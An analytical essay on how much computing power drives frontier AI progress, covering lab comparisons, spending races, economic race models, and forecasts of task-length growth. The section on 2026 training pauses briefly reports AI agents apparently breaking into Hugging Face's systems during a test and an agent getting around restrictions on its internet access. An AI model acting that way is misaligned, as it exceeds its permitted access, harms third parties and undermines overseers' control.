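GPT-5 is the example people cite most often against the importance of compute. It was a better model than GPT-4.5, though its final training run was probably much smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was getting better results from post-training in 2025, but it would have needed more time to expand post-training to the size of GPT-4.5's whole run, and it faced strong pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship, once it had learned to use more compute productively in post-training.

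OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. That seems likely, although the $9 billion covers all of OpenAI's research and nobody outside the company knows how much went into GPT-5. The case is good evidence that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's quality, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made GPT-5 with less compute overall.

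Meta's chip fleet is only limited evidence of how much computing power improves models. Meta owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI's rough guess is that only about half of it went to Meta's frontier laboratory. Meta also seems to have decided that it was short of good researchers. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay in 2025 and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta's example shows that owning many chips is not enough to build the most capable models. It doesn't show how well a stronger team would have used the same chips, or how much worse Meta's models would have been with fewer.

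xAI is a better test, because it put its chips into a frontier model, Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, in August 2025, with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and most comparisons rated it at least as highly. The largest known training run thus gave xAI a lead of weeks at most. A young company had assembled the hardware faster than anyone else, but it had a shorter history of research to draw on and less data from users.

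In 2026 xAI's parent company, SpaceX, rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. The deal suggests that xAI had more chips than it could use well. It equally suggests that compute is valuable, since a developer with strong models and researchers was willing to pay that much for more.

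Rankings of the leading laboratories are only a rough test of whether more compute produces more capable models, because the laboratories' compute differs by less than people tend to assume. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold lead amounts to about nine months of growth, and a somewhat better method or dataset can make up for that. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic then, but Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding in May 2026.

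The performance of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, is harder to explain. The best of them are only about four months behind the best closed models, according to estimates based on broad sets of tests. Models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Yet many developers of open models have far less compute. By the estimates above, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on final runs in 2024 as MiniMax did on its models of 2025. A developer that used the leader's methods with a fifteenth of the compute should trail by a little over a year, if the leader's compute and methods together improved 11-fold a year.

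The smaller gap probably means followers are learning from the leaders. They read papers, hear rumours and know which results are possible, so they can skip many failed experiments. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these are likely to include other AI laboratories.

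If followers use less compute on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, so Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to a known test more easily than to varied real work.

A short lag therefore shows that a developer can copy a capability with much less compute than it took to reach it first. It is weak evidence of how fast the leaders would progress with fewer chips, because the followers depend on the leaders' work. A short lag also limits how long a lead in compute stays valuable, and it means that faster progress at the frontier soon reaches developers who could not have paid for it themselves.

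### Whether research is short of chips or of researchers

If most research compute goes to experiments, how much a larger fleet of chips speeds up progress depends on what limits research. Some people think laboratories have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Others think good researchers are scarcer than chips, and that choosing experiments better would make up for a lot of missing hardware.

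Economists describe such cases with a production function that combines two inputs. Let K be experimental compute and L research labour, both set to 1 today, and let the pace of research be

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is −1, they are poor substitutes, and unlimited labour with today's compute would only double the pace. If ρ is −0.25, the pace could rise to at most 16 times today's. If ρ is zero or above, adding labour could raise the pace without limit.

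The same ceilings apply to compute when the number of researchers is fixed. Ten times the compute makes research 1.8 times as fast at ρ = −1 and 2.7 times as fast at ρ = −0.25. Setting both weights to one half is arbitrary, but very large fleets should speed up research by much less than in proportion to their size unless research labour grows too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. They collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the laboratories changed their mix as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. In their basic model, the two inputs replaced each other easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier models, so that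 the same amount of compute allows fewer of them each year, the inputs hardly replaced each other at all. Ten years of data from four companies is not enough to decide between the two versions, so the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near full scale.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) argues that limited computing power mostly doesn't prevent such an explosion. Frontier training runs have grown so much that laboratories can run few experiments close to that size, yet methods have kept improving. Researchers can also get more from each experiment by designing it better, catching bugs beforehand and stopping a failing run early. As methods become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

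Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests the opposite. If the most valuable improvements are apparent only in large models, a laboratory limited to small experiments would miss them, however clever its staff. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, which is consistent with this view. But a laboratory might also spend this way if it had money for chips and couldn't find enough people it wanted to hire, which is roughly how Meta behaved in 2025.

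AI models that do research work may soon provide better evidence. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If writing code had been the main limit on research, Anthropic's progress should have become many times faster, and nothing public suggests a change of that size. But code is an unreliable measure of research, since models can write a lot of unnecessary code, and Anthropic's compute also grew greatly over the same period. Developers that remove one obstacle also tend to meet another, which could be deciding what to test just as easily as having enough chips to run the tests.

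A laboratory using AI systems to do research would still need compute, because those systems run on chips. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the models that propose experiments and the experiments themselves. If research labour is the scarce input, more chips can now supply some of it, which was not true when every researcher was human.

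## Whether rivalry between the companies speeds up the frontier

Competitors' actions may influence how many of its chips a developer with a fixed number uses for research. Rivalry could speed up progress at the frontier by making companies buy more compute or put more of it into research. It could also slow progress, because it divides the world's chips among companies that hide their results from each other.

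### The spending race

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than in the same quarter a year earlier, and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total at about $410 billion, and the four companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The table gives their plans in billions of dollars.

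| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in July | 2026 plan in October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |

All four companies raised their plans between January and July. They may have been responding to each other, or each may have seen more demand from its own customers, which is closer to how the companies explain it. Amazon's management told investors that AI is a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that its cloud business can grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

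*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) looks at motives instead. It argues that if the people running AI companies believe the winner of the race will decide humanity's future, they will spend more on research than they would without fierce competition. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how much more.

The companies' cash flow is better evidence that more than ordinary caution is driving their spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting these results. They still plan to spend more in 2027, when Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could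 spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Fear of falling behind would explain these plans, but so would great confidence in the returns.

Extra spending doesn't buy a proportional amount of compute while memory and wafers are scarce. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so in that case suppliers rather than rivals determined how much it spent.

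### Faster chip releases and better bargaining

The Straits Times reports that Google used to release a new AI processor every two years but released two at once in 2026. The November variants don't count as new designs because they reuse silicon from those processors. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how quickly chips improve, since the TPU 8t has only about 37% more peak 8-bit speed than Ironwood, which Google announced a year earlier.

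Competition seems to have influenced what Nvidia sells. Nvidia long promoted its GPUs for every AI task, but it now also offers specialised inference chips with technology from the start-up Groq. Anthropic and OpenAI are each working on a chip, with teams that include people who previously worked on Google's TPUs. These projects may produce better hardware, but they also take experienced engineers away from Google's existing programme.

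A developer that can use several kinds of chip can ask each supplier for a better price. Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027, and OpenAI reportedly plans to buy some. But Google says all its available TPUs are already under contract. Threatening to switch gives a developer little leverage when the other supplier has nothing left to sell, and even a successful threat mostly lowers the price of chips and does little to increase the number available.

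### The cost of separate efforts

Suppose three laboratories each have 100,000 chips. None can do a training run that needs 250,000, although together they have enough. They will also repeat some of each other's work. If each lab picks 100 experiments at random from the same list of 200, their 300 runs will cover only about 175 different experiments. A single laboratory with the same budget could finish the whole list and have 100 runs left over. Real duplication is less wasteful than this, since repeating an experiment can catch an error and different teams will think of different experiments.

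Secrecy may slow the frontier less than dividing the chips among companies does. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, from methods shared across the field and from methods specific to one company. Company-specific methods explained 14–18% of the differences between models. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. They note that this helps explain the race to invest.

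However, their data end in March 2025, and they calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training text. That calculation leaves out most reinforcement learning, where secret methods may matter more. Secrets also don't last long, judging by Epoch AI's finding that open models lag the frontier by four months.

Supporting several chip types adds to the repeated work, because each developer has to adapt its own software to every chip it uses. The engineers who do this could otherwise be doing research.

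Competition may also make a better AI model less profitable. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI growth and energy investment, includes a version with two developers. Each developer's revenue can rise more slowly with capability when the other is improving too, which weakens the incentive to expand. Rivalry would instead strengthen that incentive if the first company to build a better model took most of the market. Which case is more realistic depends on how easily customers switch to a slightly better model.

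### An economic model of a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but would all lose everything in a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory has its own compute, which doubles every six months. It puts a share x of this compute into improving its models and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Research also becomes ten times faster over the period because the AI systems help with it. At x = 50%, the period lasts 18 months. For any other share, its length T in months follows from

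2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50 / x).

If a laboratory halves its share to 25%, it finishes only 4.1 months later, at 22.1 months. The delay is short because the laboratory does more of its research later, when it has more chips.

Going slower gives safety research more time. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the risks over the whole period. Each month of delay reduces H, and a laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough.

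If one rule bound all three laboratories, a month's delay would be worthwhile whenever it reduced H by more than 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. One of them would still win the prize, so the industry would lose nothing else by waiting. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds, and waiting lowers its chance of winning. It therefore requires a reduction of

N·r + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

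N is the number of laboratories, r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and κ measures how much finishing early helps. When κ is 7.5%, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

| Case | Compute used for research | Length of period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
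| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, with an early finish helping half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, with no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months are an assumption of the model, not a finding. Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model does show how strong the contest must be for laboratories to move that fast, given how much risk a delay would remove.

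The model also leaves out two effects that matter for the pace. In the model, compute grows at the same rate however many rivals there are, so rivalry can't increase spending on chips. Each additional laboratory also starts with a full set of its own chips, but if chips were scarce, they would have to come from the other laboratories' supply.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much dividing the chips slows research. If a single laboratory owned all three fleets and still put half its compute into research, it would finish in 12.5 months instead of 18. It would take the same 18 months as the three rivals if it put only a sixth of its compute into research. With a fixed supply of chips, rivalry between three equal laboratories therefore speeds up the frontier only if it makes them devote more than three times as large a share of compute to research as a single owner would. This threshold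 doesn't depend on how strongly research responds to compute, but it would be lower if the laboratories learned from one another.

In Gan's scenario, rivalry easily passes this test because a laboratory without rivals would do almost no capability research. Real companies are harder to judge. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, but nobody knows whether it would have used less than a sixth without competitors.

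### How the results change with the assumptions

The results depend most on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay for a 1.7% reduction in H instead of 8.25%. Removing the reward for finishing early then closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario. These percentages also depend on the order of the calculation, and fall to 20% and 39% if each laboratory first has to count all the risk it creates.

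If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, laboratories would put more than half their compute into research even with no reward for finishing early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5–10% chance of catastrophe, though the surveys didn't ask about this exact scenario. Someone who considers the danger that small has much less reason to think that the reward is what makes laboratories hurry.

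The delay depends less on how strongly research speed responds to compute. If doubling research compute doubled the speed of research, halving the research share would delay the end by 5.4 months instead of 4.1. If doubling the speed took sixteen times the compute, the delay would be 2.6 months. Both figures come from the same calculation with a different exponent, and both assume a full-speed period of 18 months.

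In Gan's model, secrecy speeds up the frontier. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the example of duplicated experiments, secrecy slowed the frontier down. The results differ because Gan's laboratories gain no extra speed from pooling their findings. In reality, publication would probably both weaken the race and make research more efficient.

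### A single laboratory with a deadline

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies nearly the same equations to a single regulated laboratory. The laboratory must reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, because Gan assumes that a competitor would otherwise overtake it. This limit replaces explicit modelling of rivals. Gan uses the model to examine whether extra compute for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

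The laboratory can move compute from customers to safety work without changing its pace. If customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, the laboratory can raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8% this way and still finish in 18 months. If it does more of that safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. From that allocation, each percentage point taken from capability research instead of customers would delay the finish by 0.11 months.

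Taking compute for safety work from capability research removes more risk per unit than taking it from customers, but it makes customers wait longer for the finished system. Taking it from research sacrifices less overall unless customers will receive more than about 63.5% of the laboratory's compute after the period ends, in which case taking it from customers does. The threshold depends on how long a research cut delays the system, how much safety knowledge accumulates without dedicated compute, and how customers value the service they lose.

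The answer also changes if capability research initially takes more than 64% of compute. Gan notes that Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to fund safety, even if customers could use all the compute it frees at the end.

This model of a single laboratory provides little evidence about rivalry itself. In the main results, no policy uses more than 5.5 months of delay, so the 12-month limit has no effect. The imagined rival never speeds up or slows down in response to the laboratory. The model also has no prices, so serving fewer customers doesn't reduce the money available for chips, though it would at a real company.

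### How often the lead has changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 tests into one measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Every lead in that period lasted less than 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

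Judging by the scores, only about eight of the 17 changes in the lead were from one company to another. Most of the others came when OpenAI improved on its own record. GPT-5 Pro, for example, replaced GPT-5 after 61 days. Some of the score differences are also too small to be reliable. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, but the uncertainty range for Fable 5 alone is 11 points wide.

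Frequent changes in the lead show that the top companies are close together, but not that being close makes them improve faster. If two developers take turns releasing a record-breaking model every three months, the lead changes four times a year whether their scores rise by 5 points a year or by 15.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause followed the discovery that during a test its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models to use tools after an agent got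 around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

In these cases, decisions about safety and security, not a shortage of chips, limited the work. The pauses also show that a company in close competition can voluntarily stop part of its training. They are weaker evidence about what happens when one company stops alone, because both companies had similar problems and paused around the same time.

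In Gan's race, one laboratory stopping alone slows the others only slightly. If it almost ends its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. By the formula above, they would finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 wouldn't slow this race either, because it requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

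A short pause may also delay progress by less than the length of the pause. Under the same assumptions about compute, stopping all capability research for two weeks at the start of the 18 months would delay the end by only about five days, because laboratories have far less compute at the start than later. A two-week stop near the end would delay it by the full two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop everything, and they kept gaining chips while they waited. The four large cloud companies' spending plans for 2026 hardly changed between July and October.

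Rivalry may have helped cause the pauses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rush their tests for dangerous capabilities. If rushed testing leads to incidents that halt training, companies lose some of the time they gained. However, there is no public evidence that competitive pressure caused the failures of 2026.

### Fewer rivals or a single chip supplier

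If Nvidia had been the only supplier of AI chips, Google, Amazon and Anthropic would have paid more for their compute. By the earlier estimates, this would have caused each of them a one-time delay of a few months. TSMC and the memory makers would probably have been almost as busy. Nvidia might have felt less pressure to improve its chips, but it would still have had to improve on the ones its customers already owned.

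The effect of having fewer frontier developers is harder to estimate. The best available comparison is between the period when GPT-4 was far ahead and the period after other companies caught up. According to Epoch AI, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration came soon after GPT-4 lost its lead, which fits the view that rivalry speeds up progress. But it also roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and training compute kept growing throughout. There was also rivalry while GPT-4 led, since other companies were already spending heavily to catch up.

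Rapid progress could also cause rivalry, since it attracts investors and new competitors. There is only one AI industry, so nobody can observe the same years with two developers instead of five. More data on scores and spending won't distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence about individual decisions could be more useful, and the release of GPT-5 provides a little. Epoch AI's account suggests that pressure from competitors hurried the release. If so, users got a better model sooner, but it came from a smaller training run than OpenAI might have attempted with more time.

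## What this means for forecasts of advanced AI

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2010, based on how many operations per second he thought the brain performs. He later moved the date to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), later forecasters still relied mainly on computing power but used it differently. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain, counted better methods as extra compute, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson also accounted for AI speeding up its own development and got 2040. Compute and methods have since improved faster than he assumed, and with updated figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

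Most current forecasts of advanced AI use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. More chips raise it directly, by allowing larger training runs, and indirectly, by allowing experiments that lead to better methods. How much in-house chips and large clusters change a forecast depends on how strong these two effects are and on whether the chips change the growth rate of compute or only change its amount once.

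### Task length as a result of compute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon on software tasks. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A:

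Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of research, describes how quickly methods improve when researchers have experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to find further improvements.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute starts growing faster, methods improve at an increasing rate until the easier discoveries run out. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it is now. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, so if experimental compute grew fourfold each year, methods would become about 3.7 times as efficient each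 year.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model requires γ to be constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

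Many things could explain two steady trends, so Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant within two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were made with nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from scores on standard tests. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

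Ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.45. This single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and test was allowed its own starting level. The figure rose to 95% after a correction for Llama, because Meta trained all sizes on the same text and the balance between model size and amount of text therefore differed between models.

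The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Neither family includes reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about compute spent on reinforcement learning. The slope also implies that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% range from roughly 2 to 37. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

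They then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards and that chips would keep getting cheaper per operation at the 2018–2025 rate. With this slowdown, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old compute trend continued.

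The delay is longer for harder milestones. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks come seven years later than on the old trend, because models can do only shorter tasks that reliably, so more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the test is real, one-week tasks at 50% reliability come seven years later than on the old trend instead of two.

These dates depend on a spending forecast that is more than a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and its rivals have also raised their spending plans. If the slowdown comes later than OpenAI expected in 2025, the same model would give a date earlier than 2033.

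### A slowdown compared with a cost saving

Suppose that horizons double every 4 months while a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's compute spending has grown. If the growth of compute falls to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time becomes

4 × log 4 / log 2.5 ≈ 6 months.

The world's chip production has been growing at about that lower rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at the same rate.

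The table compares this slowdown with the one-time saving calculated earlier from in-house chips, which give a company 1.43 times as much compute for the same budget. A working day is 8 hours, a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Growth of compute per year | Horizon doubles every | From one-day to one-month tasks | From one-day to one-year tasks | Value of a one-time 1.43-fold gain |
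|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4.0 months | 18 months | 32 months | 3.1 months |
| 3x | 5.0 months | 22 months | 40 months | 3.9 months |
| 2.5x | 6.1 months | 27 months | 48 months | 4.7 months |
| 1.7x | 10.5 months | 46 months | 83 months | 8.1 months |

The bottom row shows how a severe wafer shortage could affect growth in computing power. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected that a limited wafer supply would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

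When growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold, one-month tasks arrive nine months later and one-year tasks sixteen months later. The saving on chips brings both forward by less than five months. If a developer gets the saving just as the slowdown begins, its lead over the old trend is gone after about nine months, and it then falls further and further behind. In-house chips would change a long-range forecast much more if they kept the world's total supply growing faster, but they have probably had little effect on it so far.

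The table may overstate the effect of a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues found that horizons and compute had grown at nearly the same rate in the past, but a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, twice the fourfold growth assumed for compute. The extra growth might come from something other than more chips, such as a change in training methods. If compute explains only fourfold growth in the horizon and the other factor of two continues even when compute slows, then cutting compute growth to 2.5-fold a year lengthens the doubling time to about five months instead of six.

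A large cluster can bring a separate gain by letting a developer put more of its chips into one training run. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its research compute for final training, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, and doubles this to 20% by cutting experiments from 90% to 80%. By the equations above, the larger run lengthens the horizon by 37%, but running fewer experiments slows improvements in methods and reduces the gain to about 30%. That equals between six weeks and three months of progress, depending on whether horizons double every four or seven months. The developer can double the training share only a few times before too little compute is left for experiments.

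Larger clusters may matter more because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, including a 1.4-fold increase from longer runs, growth will fall to about 2.9-fold once runs stop lengthening, unless the developer adds chips faster. Larger clusters would then help maintain the growth rate rather than raise it.

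### When frontier developers have taken up the spare compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's compute because they started with a small share of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long this can last. If two developers use 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, their share is multiplied by 4/3 every year. It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after just under five.

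Once a few developers use nearly all the available AI compute, their compute can't grow faster than total production. Any further acceleration has to come from more factories, power plants and capital spending.

Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and the date is sensitive to the growth rates. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two developers would reach 80% in about three years. Epoch AI's main estimate is that the five largest developers together used about 38% of running compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would reach 80% around the middle of 2028, but there is little evidence that all five are growing that fast.

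In-house chips probably bring this point closer because they give Google's and Amazon's customers, above all Anthropic, a way to increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. To the extent that these chips take memory and wafers from other chip designers, they speed up frontier developers' growth now but leave less room for it later.

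Increasing compute fourfold each year after 2027 would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much compute as the year before takes about three times as much money. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $9 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

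Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if developers can't keep scaling compute rapidly, although that scaling has driven much of the progress so far. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still adds to its supply, and each year's chips are better than the last. Developers can also keep using the chips they have to train new models and find better methods.

Sales data do not clearly show whether a slowdown has already begun. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the sales figures.

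### Longer construction times

Larger investments in compute also take longer to deliver it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares how long developers wait for compute at different levels of spending. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. New data centres take one to two years, and very large ones with their own power plants take two to three. At around $300 billion, developers would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

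Compute growth slows because investors fund one expansion at a time, waiting to see how much the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to each wait. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, or around 2035 allowing for longer waits.

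A simple calculation shows how such a long delay can build up. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each yearly step takes about four months longer than the one before. Five steps bring $15 billion to nearly $800 billion and add waits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total.

The result depends on how much waiting each tenfold increase adds, which Epoch AI doesn't know well. In the same article, it refers to eight months but says that four is also plausible. In the simple calculation, eight months gives a total delay of about three and a half years, and four months gives less than two years.

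Most developments since then have contradicted the prediction. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. SpaceXAI had the first chips at Colossus 2 running in about eight months. The article forecast that Meta's Hyperion would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will pass 1.5 gigawatts in 2028. Companies have avoided some of the delays, for instance by putting up tents or bringing in gas turbines.

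Chip factories are harder to speed up, and most of the money for them has yet to be spent. TSMC's additional 3-nanometre factory should start volume production only in 2028, and companies that design their own chips have to wait for it as Nvidia does. The argument about construction times is therefore more convincing for the years after 2028 than for 2026 and 2027.

### How the main forecasts treat compute

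The AI Futures Project, which has one of the most detailed public models, forecasts several milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a company's training compute and software efficiency determine what its AI can do. The company's research depends on human staff, AI systems and experimental compute. As AI takes over coding, researchers can set up experiments faster, but they increasingly have to wait for chips to run them on. Growth in compute and staff also slows over time in the model. In most of its simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress toward human-level AI, so a few per cent more chips has a limited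 effect.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group said in its next update that its dates had become slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, another member, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

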